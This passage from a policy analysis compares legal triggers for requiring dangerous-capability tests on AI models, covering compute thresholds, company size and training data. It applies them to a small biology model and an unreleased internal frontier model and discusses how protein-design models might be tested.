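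A law could require testing when a model exceeds a compute threshold, when its developer spends more than a set amount on AI research, or when an earlier version came close to having a dangerous ability. It should also require new tests after major changes, because better tools or further training may let a model do dangerous tasks it previously couldn't.

### The biology model and the internal model

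| Trigger | Small biology model | Internal frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII designation | No, because it isn't a general-purpose model | Only if the EU treats it as on the market |
| Developers' own thresholds | Only if its maker has adopted some | Yes, but the company does the grading |
| US framework of June 2026 | No, the tests concern cyber abilities | Access is tied to a planned release |
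| Perplexity limit | No, it doesn't predict ordinary text | Yes, if the limit applies before release |
| Company revenue or spending | Depends on who owns it | Yes, if the company is large enough |
| Compute, then tests | Missed at the first step | Covered if it exceeds the compute line |

Unreleased frontier models already exist. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models of this kind, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A rule that requires testing before release doesn't apply to such a model while its developer keeps it in-house, even if hundreds of employees use it every day. To cover it, the law would have to require tests before wide internal use. A trigger based on company size suits this case best, since the duty to test would already exist when training ended, and the regulator would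 know which company to ask.

The small biology model could escape every trigger in the table, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. Coverage under a company-size trigger would depend on who owned the model. A large AI company's duties might extend to it, but a university laboratory with the same model would have none.

For biology, training data would be a better first criterion. A law could require testing for any model trained on a substantial number of sequences from viruses that infect people, whatever the model cost to train. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, was trained without viruses that infect humans, animals and plants for safety reasons, so developers can tell whether such a rule would apply to them. Someone could later train a downloaded copy on the missing sequences, and the law would have to treat the result as a new model.

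Models that output protein sequences would also need different tests. Beginners get little from such a model, so a trial like Hong and colleagues' would find almost no benefit and could wrongly clear it. It could help specialists instead, but fully testing whether its designs work would mean making something dangerous. Testers would have to use harmless relatives of dangerous viruses and infer how the dangerous ones would behave, so setting a pass mark would take more judgement than counting successful break-ins.
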